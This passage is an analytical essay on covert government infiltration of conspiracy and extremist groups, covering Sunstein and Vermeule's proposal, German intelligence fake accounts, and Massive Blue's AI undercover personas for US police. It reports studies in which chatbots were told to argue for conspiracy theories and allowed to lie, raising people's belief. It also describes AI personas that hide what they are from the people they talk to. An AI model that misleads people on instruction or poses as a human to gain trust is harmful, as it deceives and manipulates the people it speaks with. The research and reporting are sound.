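Unlike most infiltration, cognitive infiltration does not require a false identity. Officials could say whom they work for, or at least not hide it. Sunstein and Vermeule cite Arabic-speaking State Department officials who joined discussions on radical Islamist websites in this way, with some success according to a 2007 newspaper story. Committed members may ignore anything an official says, but Sunstein and Vermeule add that resistance to evidence is a matter of degree, so even open participation could persuade some people.

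Officials could also take part "anonymously or even with false identities". Sunstein and Vermeule think this might achieve more but could also backfire badly if members found out. They call both approaches potentially useful and don't choose between them. Coady (2018), in *Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule on Conspiracy Theories*, misquotes them as saying that officials "should" participate anonymously, when they wrote "would" and were describing an option. Correcting the quotation softens the criticism but doesn't remove it, because they still defend false identities as a tool of government.

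Sunstein and Vermeule became less enthusiastic about cognitive infiltration over time. In the abstract of their 2008 working paper, *Conspiracy Theories*, they called it the "best response". By 2009 they called it "potentially promising". In *Conspiracy Theories and Other Dangerous Ideas* (2014), which Sunstein wrote alone, he concentrated on terrorist threats arising from conspiracy theories in foreign countries. He also acknowledged that hidden identities raise ethical concerns, and wrote that officials should not conceal who they are except in unusual circumstances, "above all, genuine national security threats". This restriction would rule out most of the domestic uses that critics feared, provided that officials did not interpret "genuine" threats too broadly.

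### Governments that conspire

The 2009 article assumes a "well-motivated government" that acts against a theory only if doing so improves social welfare. Glenn Greenwald, who later published some of the GCHQ slides, attacked this assumption in Salon's *Obama confidant's spine-chilling proposal* (2010). He argued that every authoritarian claims to have good motives, and that the American government had itself spread some of the most destructive false theories of the time, such as the supposed alliance between Saddam Hussein and al-Qaida.

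Sunstein and Vermeule concede that example, but reply that policy analysts normally assume good motives. That assumption is reasonable for working out what an ideal government should do, but much less useful for deciding what powers to give a real one. The article names no court, legislature or inspector that would check how officials used this power.

David Coady, a philosopher at the University of Tasmania, points to COINTELPRO, an FBI programme that infiltrated, disrupted and discredited civil rights, anti-war and feminist groups. FBI agents tried to drive Martin Luther King to suicide. Activists exposed the programme by burgling an FBI office, which counts against the idea that a free press and official checks bring such secrets to light.

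Sunstein and Vermeule say that they do not mean "1960s-style infiltration" to collect information for possible prosecutions. Coady sees no reason to trust that a new programme would keep to this limit. The Pentagon defended its anti-vaccine accounts by appealing to counterterrorism, which supports his view.

Greenwald also argued that the plan was probably illegal. American law bars the government from using "covert propaganda" at home, meaning government material that appears to come from someone else. Sunstein and Vermeule specify "(legal)" tactics without explaining which tactics are legal. If Greenwald is right, officials could still join American groups openly, but they could lawfully use false identities only in foreign groups, if at all. Greenwald found no evidence that the Obama administration had adopted a programme exactly like the one in the article.

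### Choosing the targets

The proposal would require someone in the government to decide which theories were false enough to undermine. Hagen (2010), in *Is Infiltration of "Extremist Groups" Justified?*, argued that it conflicts with the values of an open society and is also "epistemically indefensible". In a later book review, Hagen questioned whether it was wise to let government agents or their allies choose which accounts of history to undermine through covert operations. Hagen is not a neutral critic, since he says he tends to agree with the book's author, David Ray Griffin, who rejects the official account of 9/11. His question can still be a good one even if he is badly wrong about 9/11.

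Even an honest official could rebut a true rumour, because governments keep secrets from most of their own staff. Sunstein and Vermeule's own footnotes include an example, the Bush administration's spying on callers without court orders, which the *New York Times* revealed in December 2005. Before then, an official could have entered a forum and rebutted a rumour about this programme, unaware that it was true.

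Sunstein and Vermeule would answer that they want to undermine only demonstrably false theories. That restriction works well for the claim that explosives brought down the World Trade Center, but badly for rumours about what a government is secretly doing now, and those are the rumours officials have the strongest interest in suppressing.

In *Conspiracy Theories and Stylized Facts*, Hagen also calls Sunstein and Vermeule's explanation for the popularity of conspiracy theories implausible and says they caricature people who doubt official accounts. He notes in the review that prominent 9/11 sceptics often know far more details about the collapse of the buildings than most people do. Sunstein and Vermeule partly accept this, writing in a footnote that many extremists have heard a great deal of information from various sides. Perhaps such people lack good answers to the particular points that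 persuaded them, rather than information in general.

### What happens if members find out

Coady thinks the proposal is self-defeating. Sunstein and Vermeule argue that people in open societies should usually reject conspiracy theories about their government because it cannot keep secrets for long. If so, members of the infiltrated groups will probably discover the infiltrators, and they will be right that the government was secretly working against them. If governments can keep such operations secret, Sunstein and Vermeule lose one of their main reasons for dismissing the theories. It is hard to tell which is true because, as Coady says, the only known conspiracies are those that somebody exposed.

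Sunstein and Vermeule accept that discovery of the infiltration could entrench the conspiracy theory, and that members might then suspect anyone who raised doubts of working for the government. But they also see a possible benefit, since a group whose members distrust one another will find it harder to recruit and organise.

That might be a good result if the group is planning violence. But it replaces the aim of correcting people's beliefs with the aim of disrupting their group, which is what COINTELPRO and GCHQ's JTRIG unit did. It also harms the sincere doubters, who are the members most likely to bring in other views, because nobody would listen to them after an exposure.

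### Hidden sponsors and private messages in Britain

The British Home Office has used a method closer to hiring private parties. Its Research, Information and Communications Unit (RICU) works on messages against extremism. In 2016 the *Guardian* reported that a private company, Breakthrough Media, had produced films, websites and social media pages for the unit without telling audiences about the government's role. Students approached by one campaign, Help for Syria, at university freshers' fairs did not know it was a government programme. In 2019 journalists revealed that This Is Woke, which presented itself to young Muslims as a media company, was also a Home Office project.

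Such a campaign can use real people who sincerely believe what they are saying instead of invented personas, but it still deceives the audience about who is paying. Sunstein and Vermeule had warned that too close a connection between a government and its outside experts would be self-defeating if it became public.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation based in London, reported in 2018 on its Counter Conversations project. Staff searched Facebook for people who expressed extreme right-wing or Islamist views. Trained mentors, some of them former extremists, then sent these people direct messages and tried to keep them talking. Only a minority of the people they approached had a sustained conversation, and few of them showed signs of changing. A change of tone in a chat is also weak evidence that someone is leaving a movement. German intelligence officers have gone further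 and posed as extremists themselves.

### Chatbots that argue with believers

The case for false identities rests partly on the premise that believers won't listen to an outsider. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) provides the best-known evidence against it. The researchers asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, then tried to change each person's mind over three rounds of conversation, which took 8.4 minutes on average. A control group talked to the model about something unrelated. The researchers told all participants that they were talking to an AI.

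From the start, the model had each person's stated reasons for believing the theory, so it could address those reasons rather than argue against the theory in general. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of its claims as true and none as false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. As first published, ratings fell 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment, and 12.3 points more in the second. In the first experiment, more than a quarter of those who discussed their theory ended up below the midpoint, compared with 2.4% of the control group. The researchers contacted these participants again after ten days and after two months, and found no significant rebound.

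In September 2026 Costello and colleagues corrected the data. The original paper reported 2,190 believers, while the corrected analysis includes 2,044 with complete ratings. The main finding did not change. Belief still fell by about 20%, and the reduction lasted at least two months.

This supports Sunstein and Vermeule's diagnosis better than their remedy. Many psychologists had thought that conspiracy theories satisfy needs such as a desire for control or certainty, in which case evidence should make little difference. Evidence did make a difference, as one would expect if believers had never heard good answers to their points. But the answers came from a machine that was not disguised as a fellow believer, so the theories were less self-sealing than they would have to be to justify using false identities.

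Later experiments suggest that the persuasive effect comes mostly from the content of the argument. *Just the facts* varied features of the conversation across eight versions with 1,297 people, and the effect persisted under most of the changes. Boissin, Costello and Alonso (2025), in *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested deception more directly by telling some of their 955 participants that the chatbot was an AI tool and others that it was a human expert. They also varied whether it spoke in a human-like way. Belief fell in every condition, with no significant differences between them.

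Pretending to be human therefore brought no detectable advantage. But Sunstein and Vermeule's claim compares a government official with a fellow member of the group. A person might accept a fact from a chatbot or an unnamed expert and reject the same fact from the Department of Homeland Security. Testing their claim would require presenting the same arguments under a government label and under the name of a fake group member.

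The participants were also volunteers who had agreed to discuss the belief, not members of a closed group approached uninvited. They talked to the chatbot with nobody from their community watching. Sunstein and Vermeule themselves say that members of closed groups hide their doubts to protect their standing. Someone who changed their mind while talking to a chatbot might therefore return to the forum and say nothing, and the most committed members might refuse to talk to it at all.

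The 2024 data show signs of this limit. The effect was smaller, at 5.8 points, among people who said the theory was extremely important to their worldview. People who distrusted institutions or AI also changed less than others, though they still changed somewhat. A false identity could therefore still help an official reach people who would otherwise refuse the conversation, even if it adds nothing to the arguments.

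Researchers have started to test whether chatbots can weaken beliefs that are closer to violent extremism. For *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues recruited 1,224 American adults who endorsed an antisemitic conspiracy theory. Conversations with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet substantially reduced that belief compared with two control conditions, and also improved attitudes towards Jews among participants who had started out unfavourable. This seems to be the closest study yet to a trial of a chatbot in counter-radicalization. But it measured survey participants' beliefs and attitudes, while a counter-radicalization programme has to show that people leave a movement or turn away from violence.

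### Models that argue for conspiracy theories

AI can also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were uncertain about, and the researchers randomly assigned a model to argue for or against it. They allowed the model to lie unless they had instructed it to be accurate. The table shows the average change in belief, on the same scale of 0 to 100.

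| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to promote a theory, it usually argued against the theory instead, and belief in it fell by 14 points. This shows that a developer can build a capable model that resists such instructions, though most models in the study did not resist them.

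Participants in the first experiment also preferred the model that misled them. They rated it as more collaborative than the model that argued against their theory, and its arguments as stronger. The researchers suggest that people liked having a half-held suspicion confirmed. An infiltrator could exploit this, since a persona that agrees with a group will probably win trust more easily than one that raises objections.

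Some of the results are more reassuring. When a model later corrected the false claims, belief fell below its starting level. Participants were also reluctant to pass on what the misleading model had told them. When models argued for a theory, the largest increase in the share who said they would post in support of it was 8.8 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. After a model argued against a theory, that share fell by 23.9 points. But the participants were uncertain at the start, so the experiments do not show how far a model could harden the views of a committed believer.

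These results make the assumption of a well-motivated government even more important to Sunstein and Vermeule's proposal. A state that can use a model to talk people out of false beliefs can also use it to talk them into others, and people have little chance to check its claims during a conversation. Telling GPT-4o to be accurate cut its ability to promote conspiracy theories by about two-thirds, but it could still mislead people by choosing and arranging true facts. That safeguard was also only an instruction in the prompt, and an agency running its own personas would write the prompt itself, without the group's members ever seeing it.

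## German intelligence officers posing as extremists online

Sunstein and Vermeule wanted infiltrators to argue with extremist groups, but German intelligence officers who join such groups online express agreement, because their job is to collect information and few extremists confide in a critic. Ronen Steinke of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a Munich newspaper, described these "virtual agents" in September 2022. They work for the Federal Office for the Protection of the Constitution (BfV), Germany's domestic intelligence service, and for its counterparts in the sixteen federal states. These agencies watch and report on people who threaten the democratic order, and have traditionally left raids and arrests to the police.

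### The accounts and what they post

Steinke reported that the BfV had invested heavily in virtual agents since 2019. The agents mainly joined far-right chat groups, but the services were also interested in left-wing extremists, Islamists and conspiracy theorists. The head of one state office called the method the future of information gathering.

Later summaries of the article give different numbers. Brussels Signal's *German intelligence agents run hundreds of dubious fake accounts on social media* (2025) reports over a hundred accounts across the federal and state offices combined. Rupp and Lindenschmid (2025), two state legislators from the far-right party AfD, report more than a hundred officers at the BfV alone, each able to run several identities, which would mean several hundred accounts.

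The AfD has asked many of the parliamentary questions on this subject. It has an interest in discrediting the BfV, which has investigated it, but the official answers are still useful. Berlin's government acknowledged in December 2024 that its intelligence office ran 236 accounts, including 59 on Facebook, 36 on X, 15 on TikTok and one on Spotify. Most were used to watch the far right, followed by Islamists. Saxony acknowledged a number in the low hundreds. *AfD enthüllt* (2026), an article in the far-right magazine ZUERST!, reports that another official answer put Berlin's total at 413 by summer 2026. If Berlin counted the same way both times, the total rose 75% in about eighteen months.

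The federal government refused to give any figures on its fake accounts in the Bundesregierung's *Berichte über Fake-Accounts des Bundesamtes für Verfassungsschutz auf Social Media* (2022), a reply to the AfD. It would not let members of parliament see the numbers even in the Bundestag's secure reading room, because it considered the slightest risk of a leak unacceptable. That reason is hard to accept for a simple total, since the state of Berlin later gave a breakdown of its accounts by platform. Thuringia's constitutional court has also ordered the state government to disclose some information about its accounts, according to a paper of the Bayerischer Landtag, Bavaria's state parliament.

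The AfD's question repeats what one officer told Steinke. She had joined the service out of idealism, to do something about the far right. To be credible, she said, she had to make statements of her own, not just share or like what others wrote. She accepted that this reinforced people's worldview, but said it was her job to "feed" the scene.

A persona that convinces extremists can also convince an intelligence officer from another office. Steinke reported that the offices therefore have to coordinate across the country so that their agents do not investigate one another.

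### What feeding the scene does

An officer who posts a racist remark to gain a group's trust makes racism look a little more popular there. That strengthens the pressures Sunstein and Vermeule described, which keep doubters quiet and push other members towards more extreme views. The officer can't easily counter these pressures, because a member who keeps urging restraint loses the access the persona was created to gain.

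How much this matters depends on the size of the group. One more hateful comment probably changes nothing in a channel with 50,000 subscribers, but in a chat with twelve active members, two officers from different offices could make up a sixth of the participants and encourage each other without knowing it. The services have the most reason to infiltrate small, closed groups, where they also distort the discussion most. Nobody has published a measurement of the effect, so the officer's admission is the best evidence that it exists.

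An active persona also distorts the state's picture of the group. Analysts judge a group partly by how many members it has, how often they post and how extreme the posts are, and the persona raises all three. The federal government answered that the BfV has internal organisational safeguards against misattributing its own covert activity. It gave no details, and the assurance does not cover the state offices, the police, journalists or academics who count hateful posts. The AfD had also asked whether officers' posts are counted in the official statistics on politically motivated crime, and the government declined to answer.

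Even if an office subtracts its officers' posts from the total, it can't subtract the replies those posts provoked or know which members would have left a quieter group. L'Indipendente's *I poliziotti agitatori infestano i gruppi su internet* (2022), an Italian article on Steinke's findings, cites critics who feared that the agents might actively encourage radicalism. It adds that the public needs to know how many agents there are to tell real danger from danger the services induced.

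### The informants in the NPD

German courts had dealt with the same problem offline. In 2001 the federal government and both chambers of parliament asked the Federal Constitutional Court to ban the National Democratic Party (NPD), a neo-Nazi party. They had to prove the party's aims from its programme and the conduct of its leaders and supporters. Some of the people they had quoted turned out to be paid informants of the intelligence services. Up to about one in seven members of the party's federal and state boards worked for a service.

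The court stopped the proceedings on 18 March 2003. Four of the seven judges wanted to continue, but a ruling against a party needed six votes, so the other three could block it. Those three held that the state inevitably influences a party when it has people in the leadership, even without a finding that informants wrote the party's programme or provoked its crimes. They also held that a party can't defend itself freely in court while its opponent's informants sit on its board.

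The states sought a ban again in 2013, after withdrawing their informants from the NPD's leadership. In January 2017, the court ruled that the services must have withdrawn undercover officers and informants from a party's leadership by the time anyone publicly announces plans to seek a ban, and must not spy on the party's legal strategy afterwards. The case for a ban also must not rest substantially on material whose content was influenced by state sources. The court found that the states had met these conditions, but refused the ban because the NPD was too weak to achieve its aims.

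These conditions are harder to meet online. A party has a board, and each service can check whether it pays anyone on it. A chat group may have only pseudonymous administrators, and a hateful comment under a politician's post could come from a supporter or from an officer at any of seventeen offices. Anyone who quoted such comments in a future case would have to ask every office whether it had written them. In 2022 the AfD asked whether BfV personas had contacted politicians or commented on parties' posts, and the government refused to answer that too.

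The rulings also apply only to party bans. They do not require the BfV to withdraw its personas from a Telegram group before describing the group as a growing threat in its annual report, although the reasoning about tainted evidence applies equally well there.

### Which offences an officer may commit

Under the federal law in force when Steinke wrote, undercover officers could join an extremist organisation, even a criminal one, to investigate it. They could not found one or steer it. They could otherwise take part in its activities on three conditions:

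- They did not infringe any individual's rights.
- The members expected it so strongly that the officer could not gain or keep access without it.
- It was proportionate to what the service hoped to learn.

If an officer seemed to have committed a serious offence, the service was normally supposed to end the deployment and inform prosecutors.

An officer could meet these conditions when posting a banned Nazi symbol in a group where everyone does so, but not when threatening a named person. Incitement to hatred is harder to classify, since it usually attacks a whole group rather than one individual, but Steinke reported that officers may sometimes commit it. Abuse hurts its victims no less when the author is only pretending. Gript, a partisan Irish outlet, quotes Steinke's remark that many victims of far-right abuse would be amazed to learn what people now post and like on the state's behalf.

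In *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Verteidigungsausschusses* (2025), a report on a military counter-intelligence bill, the Deutscher Bundestag's defence committee described virtual agents as staff who covertly build up or exploit a person's trust on social networks or other online platforms, with or without a long-term cover identity. The committee wanted the same rules for them as for other undercover staff, except that they would need a court order only if they met the target in person and then continued for more than six months.

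The committee based this on a 2008 judgment in which the Constitutional Court held that people who communicate online can't expect legal protection for their trust in the other person's identity and honesty. That is reasonable for a stranger's first message but less convincing after a year of daily private conversation, which may reveal more about someone than a single meeting in a café. Under the committee's wording, only the meeting could eventually lead to a judge's involvement.

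### The services' defence

According to L'Indipendente, the BfV argues that it can't monitor the far right effectively without virtual agents. Extremists plan in closed groups, which officers can't see if they read only public posts. Working online is also much safer for officers than attending neo-Nazi meetings, where members may attack someone they suspect.

Another advantage of virtual agents over paid informants is that the government does not have to give money to extremists. Tino Brandt, who led a neo-Nazi network in Thuringia in the 1990s, received about 200,000 marks from the state's intelligence office and later said he had spent much of it on the movement. Three members of that network went underground and formed the National Socialist Underground (NSU), which committed a series of racist murders.

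The same case shows how little infiltration can achieve. Glathe and Varga note in *Enemy Within?* that the intelligence services had heavily infiltrated the NSU's supporters, yet bystanders and the police uncovered the group in 2011.

Infiltration has also helped to stop plots. In April 2022 police arrested members of a group that had organised partly on Telegram and planned to kidnap the health minister, Karl Lauterbach. An undercover officer had posed as an arms dealer. But this was a police operation against particular suspects, so it is better evidence for targeted deception than for running hundreds of long-term personas. The BfV may also have had successes that it can't reveal. As long as the government withholds even the number of accounts, outsiders can't weigh any such successes against the propaganda BfV officers wrote.

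### The 2026 reform

The Bundestag passed a broad reform of intelligence law on 13 November 2026 (Hausding, 2026, *Bundestag reformiert das Nachrichtendienstrecht*). beck-aktuell's *Nachrichtendienstreform beschlossen* (2026) lists secretly entering homes, blocking data traffic and disabling servers among the services' new powers. For virtual agents, the important change may be that the BfV can now intervene as well as observe. Interior minister Alexander Dobrindt gave the example of a planned bombing, in which he wanted the BfV to be able to defuse, swap or tamper with the explosives.

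An officer who has spent months in a chat group could readily help with such an operation, which would make it harder to maintain the old distinction between investigating a group and steering it. Gottfried Curio of the AfD accused the government of building a "Stasi 2.0", after the East German secret police, that would manipulate, sabotage and deceive. Independent lawyers also objected. Bäcker (2026), in *So etwas tut ein Rechtsstaat nicht*, argued that the BfV's new "protective measures" undercut basic standards of the rule of law to an unprecedented extent. Timu (2026), in *Vom Aufklären zum Abwehren*, objected that the constitution reserves averting international terrorism for the Federal Criminal Police Office.

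The objection most relevant to infiltration comes from the civil-liberties group Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte. In *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Reform des Nachrichtendienstrechts*, Görlitz (2026) pointed out for the group that intelligence services may start surveillance earlier than the police, and on weaker grounds, because they only observe. If they also intervene, they lose this justification. The July draft she examined also moved most oversight to a single body, the Independent Control Council, which she thought lacked the technical expertise and staff. Nina Warken, the minister responsible for the foreign intelligence service, told the Bundestag that the reform strengthened oversight.

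### What automated posting would change

No public evidence shows that a German service has used a language model to write a virtual agent's messages. The reform gives the services new powers to use AI, but the uses that Görlitz lists from the draft are automated data analysis, biometric matching and training AI on the BfV's data, which all involve information the service already holds rather than what its personas say. *Anything goes in der „Zeitenwende“?* (Buchheim and Harnisch, 2026) criticises lawmakers for restraining the foreign service and the BfV differently, and argues that the BfV deserves the tighter control.

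If a service automated the posting, its contribution to extremism could grow quickly. At present, officers' working hours limit how much the state adds to a group. In a hypothetical chat with 100 posts a day, two officers writing five posts each would account for 10%. If software let each officer add three equally active personas, the state would write 40 of 130 posts, or 31%, before any real member had replied to them. Personas from different offices could also keep a conversation going after the real extremists had lost interest.

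The legal conditions would also be harder to apply. An officer is supposed to join in only where access depends on it, which requires judging a particular group at a particular moment. A model told to stay active and fit in would tend to post even when no one expected it to. An officer could approve each message, but that would use up much of the time saved, and the officer might start approving messages without much thought.

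Software can log every message it writes, so the seventeen offices could compare logs and exclude their own posts from their assessments far more reliably than officers could from memory. A service could also use AI only to read and sort what its existing personas can see, which would add no accounts or posts to the group.

The rules in the military counter-intelligence bill were written for people and fit software poorly. The bill defines virtual agents as members of staff, so it is unclear whether it covers a program that builds trust without an officer writing the messages. If it does, the court order requirement would rarely apply, because a program can't meet anyone in person.

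## AI personas sold to American police

Massive Blue, a company in New York, offers American police software that would write posts for them, whereas the German officers wrote their own. It markets the product, Overwatch, as a set of "lifelike virtual agents" that infiltrate criminal networks and talk to suspects by text message and on social media. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from a joint investigation that WIRED and 404 Media, a technology news site, published in April 2025 (The Marshall Project, 2025). The reporters filed dozens of public records requests and obtained contracts, emails and a sales presentation (404 Media, *This ‘College Protester’ Isn’t Real. It’s an AI-Powered Undercover Bot for Cops*).

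### Overwatch and Pinal County

According to Criminal Legal News' *AI Honeypots*, Overwatch scans public social media and other channels for possible suspects, then adopts a persona to approach them. One sample persona is Jason, a shy, bilingual 14-year-old whose parents came from Ecuador. Another is a 25-year-old woman from Dearborn, Michigan, with Yemeni parents, who speaks the right dialect of Arabic and uses the encrypted messaging app Signal. Malwarebytes' *The AI chatbot cop squad is here (Lock and Code S06E09)* (2025) describes "Heidi", a lonely, divorced 36-year-old activist from San Francisco. The company's other personas include pimps, escorts, a "college protester" and an "external recruiter for protests".

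An adult who propositions Jason has probably committed a crime, but it is less clear what crime Heidi would uncover. 404 Media found that Massive Blue designed the personas to collect intelligence on "college protesters" and "radicalized" activists as well as on suspected drug and human traffickers.

The best-documented buyer is Pinal County, Arizona. Liberty Nation, summarising WIRED's article, reports that the county signed a $360,000 contract for round-the-clock monitoring and up to 50 AI personas in three categories of investigation. Criminal Legal News puts the cost at nearly half a million dollars, but only the $360,000 figure is attributed to the contract. Arizona's Department of Public Safety paid with a grant meant for preventing human trafficking.

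At that price, 50 personas cost $7,200 each. If the Air Force bought all 500 personas in its notice, Ntrepid's software cost it about $5,500 per persona, and it still had to pay people to conduct the conversations. If Overwatch's personas can hold conversations by themselves, most of the saving is in officers' time.

When Kevin Cavanaugh, one of the county's elected supervisors, asked the chief deputy to explain the programme, the deputy replied that the details were essentially trade secrets and that he did not want to "tip our hand to the bad guys". Massive Blue would not tell reporters which departments used Overwatch or how many arrests it had led to. Its founder said that disclosing proprietary information could endanger investigations and trafficking victims. That is a fair reason to withhold a persona's name or writing style, but the total number of arrests would not help a trafficker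 recognise a persona.

Jason Koebler, a co-founder of 404 Media, asked the county for its presentations, usage policies, legal opinions and case reports on Overwatch. The correspondence in his *Massive Blue (Pinal County)* shows that the county released redacted documents in August and September 2024. Koebler appealed because the company's initial presentations and some email attachments were missing. The county's lawyers asked him to identify the missing material and closed the request when he did not reply.

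### Marketing and results

As of summer 2024, 404 Media knew of no arrests that Overwatch had led to. Pinal County's sheriff said there had been none after six months of use, though the office was following a lead in an arson case. The lack of arrests leaves very little evidence for the company's claims, but it doesn't prove that the product fails, because trafficking investigations can take longer than six months.

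A current language model can certainly chat like a shy teenager who enjoys anime. It is doubtful whether the software can pick out real suspects from public posts, or whether its conversations produce evidence that a court will accept, and a written persona profile doesn't show that it can do either.

Malwarebytes stated in May 2025 that police departments across the United States were already using Overwatch. The introduction to WBUR's radio interview with Koebler, *AI online personas for cops spark First Amendment issues* (August 2026), described a company offering AI personas to departments across the country but named no customers and gave no results.

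Koebler's other records requests had mixed results. The sheriff's office in Cochise County, on the Mexican border, found 83 pages about the company, some of them duplicates, according to Koebler's *Massive Blue (Cochise County Sheriff's Office)*. Massive Blue had pitched the product to the Texas Department of Public Safety, which released some redacted records at once and others after the state's attorney general had ruled on them, according to Koebler's *Massive Blue (Texas Department of Public Safety)* (2024). Neither response establishes that the agency bought anything. After months of reminders, Koebler learned that the sheriff of Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix, had no records on the company, according to *Massive Blue (Maricopa County Sheriff)* (2024). The Fort Worth police, the Arlington police and the Dallas County sheriff also had none.

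Software for undercover accounts run by people has spread further. According to S.T.O.P. (2026), a campaign group that opposes police surveillance, the New York Police Department listed Ntrepid, the Air Force's supplier, in its February 2026 disclosures of surveillance technology. Vendors advertise software that creates undercover accounts in bulk, and one officer can run hundreds or thousands of them, according to Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional lawyers.

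### The case for using it against child abuse

A recent investigation in Livonia, Michigan, shows why police might want such a tool. Bot Mutiny's *Livonia Police Used AI-Generated Teen Photo, Clearview AI and Flock in Sting* (2026) summarises 404 Media's account of an officer's affidavit. No court has yet tested the affidavit's allegations. The officer, McKailey Scott, opened a dating app account under the name "Caleb", with an AI-generated picture of a teenage boy and no stated age. A man who worked in maintenance at a high school near Chicago wrote to Caleb, and they moved to WhatsApp. The man expressed sexual interest when Caleb said he was 15. They exchanged explicit messages for days, and the man planned to drive to Caleb's home while Caleb's parents were out. Police identified him partly through facial recognition and arrested him.

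AI supplied only the photograph, which meant police did not have to use a picture of a real child. Scott wrote the messages, so Caleb was not an AI persona. But the messages to one suspect took an officer several days. A model would save most of that time and spare officers from writing explicit messages in a child's voice. Even the Brennan Center, a legal institute that often criticises police monitoring, accepts that targeted use of social media can be appropriate and productive.

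This kind of operation also does relatively little harm to innocent people. Caleb waited for others to write first, and an adult who had made a mistake could have left the conversation on learning his age.

The argument is weaker for trafficking. A persona posing as an escort or a pimp may meet victims as often as it meets traffickers, and a frightened victim might confide in it. Criminal Legal News asks what would happen if a persona told a victim to kill themselves, as other chatbots have told users. A well-designed model might recognise someone in danger, but an officer would still have to be watching to send help.

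The argument mostly fails for political groups. Joining a protest is legal, so nearly everything a persona recorded in a protest group would be lawful speech. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 activists are planning violence, and that the software flags nine of them and 2% of the others. Police would have a list of about 209 people, of whom about 200 were not planning violence. The "external recruiter for protests" would be worse, because it would presumably encourage people to attend the events that police then watched.

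Police could reasonably use an AI persona against particular activists they already suspected of planning an attack. But the evidence against those people would justify it, not their politics, and with only a few suspects, an officer could hold the conversations instead of an AI.

### Minneapolis and Memphis

American police had used false accounts against political groups long before anyone offered them AI personas. After a Minneapolis officer murdered George Floyd in 2020, the Minnesota Department of Human Rights examined about a decade of the city's policing. In April 2022 it reported a pattern of racial discrimination that included the use of covert social media accounts. Officers had posed as Black community members to watch and contact Black people, Black organisations and elected officials who were not suspected of any crime. One officer used a covert account to message a local branch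 of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, criticising the group. Another used one to accept an invitation to the birthday party of a prominent Black civil rights lawyer. The state found no public safety purpose for this activity, and no sign that the police had used their covert accounts to track white supremacist groups. In 2023 the city signed a court-enforceable settlement with the state.

The message to the NAACP is the most troubling example because a police officer went beyond surveillance and took part in an argument about a civil rights group while pretending to be one of the people it represents.

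In Memphis, a police sergeant used a Facebook account under the name "Bob Smith" to pose as an activist and befriend people involved in Black Lives Matter and other protests. This let the police see posts that activists had shared only with friends. Officers put information about activists into briefings that they sent outside the department, including to local companies.

Memphis, unusually, had already promised not to do this. In 1978 the city settled a lawsuit over police spying by accepting a court order that banned "political intelligence", meaning the collection of information about people's beliefs, opinions and associations. The American Civil Liberties Union of Tennessee went to court to enforce the order, and in October 2018 a federal judge ruled that the city had violated it. The judge required new training and written rules for undercover accounts, and appointed an independent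 monitor.

Neither case established a general ban on false accounts. Memphis violated an order of a kind that most cities have never been under, and Minnesota's findings rested on a state law against discrimination. Police elsewhere may not be bound by any such rule. Just Security, a legal journal, reports that few police departments restrict undercover accounts and that many let officers monitor people online without a clear reason, documentation or supervision. After a years-long inquiry, the Brennan Center (2026) found that Boston's police monitor social media broadly without specific policies to protect political activity.

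### Why police may lie about who they are

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bars unreasonable searches, but courts have seldom treated a conversation with a disguised agent as a search. In the leading case, *Hoffa v. United States* (1966), Teamsters union head Jimmy Hoffa had talked about bribing jurors in front of a union colleague who was informing for the government. The Supreme Court held that the Constitution does not protect a wrongdoer's mistaken belief that a confidant will keep a secret. Under the related third-party doctrine, people who voluntarily share information with anyone lose their reasonable expectation of privacy in it. Someone who accepts a friend request from a fake police account therefore loses that expectation in whatever they share with the account.

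In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center argues that online personas differ from the colleague who informed on Hoffa. Hoffa could see whom he was talking to, but an online persona could be anyone, anywhere, and one officer can play several people at once, each designed for a particular target. She writes that it is a stretch to call such a person an "invited guest", which is how the court treated Hoffa's colleague.

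An invented identity is probably not enough to change the result. In *Lewis v. United States*, decided the same day as *Hoffa*, a federal agent gave a false name over the telephone to get invited to a man's home to buy drugs, and the court allowed that too.

Levinson-Waldman's point about scale is more promising. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required a warrant for seven days or more of a phone's location records, partly because technology had made such tracking cheap. Fifty personas running around the clock raise a similar concern. But the court also stressed that phones transmit location data automatically, whereas people choose what to tell a new friend. American law has no general rule requiring police to reveal that a suspect is talking to a machine, and the EU's AI Act exempts authorised police systems from its disclosure requirement.

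### Entrapment

Police may offer someone an opportunity to commit a crime, but they may not talk an otherwise unwilling person into it. Under the federal test for entrapment, a court asks whether the government induced the crime and whether the defendant was already predisposed to commit it.

*Jacobson v. United States* (1992) is the closest precedent for a persona operation. Two federal agencies wrote to a Nebraska farmer for 26 months, posing as five invented organisations and a pen pal, before he ordered an illegal magazine containing sexual images of minors. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because prosecutors had not proved that he was predisposed to commit the crime before the government first contacted him.

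A chatbot could easily repeat that campaign against thousands of people. If it is told to keep a suspect talking, its messages may become warmer or more insistent whenever the suspect loses interest. The Blaze's *New AI policing program could entrap innocent Americans* shows that this worry exists on the right as well as the left.

Arizona, where Pinal County bought Overwatch, makes the entrapment defence difficult to use. Defendants must admit the main elements of the offence, then prove by clear and convincing evidence that the idea came from the police or their agents, that the police or their agents urged them to commit the offence, and that they were not already predisposed to commit it. Police do not entrap someone merely by using a ruse or concealing their identity. A court would probably attribute a persona's words to the police who deployed it, but the defendant would still need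 a record of who first suggested the crime.

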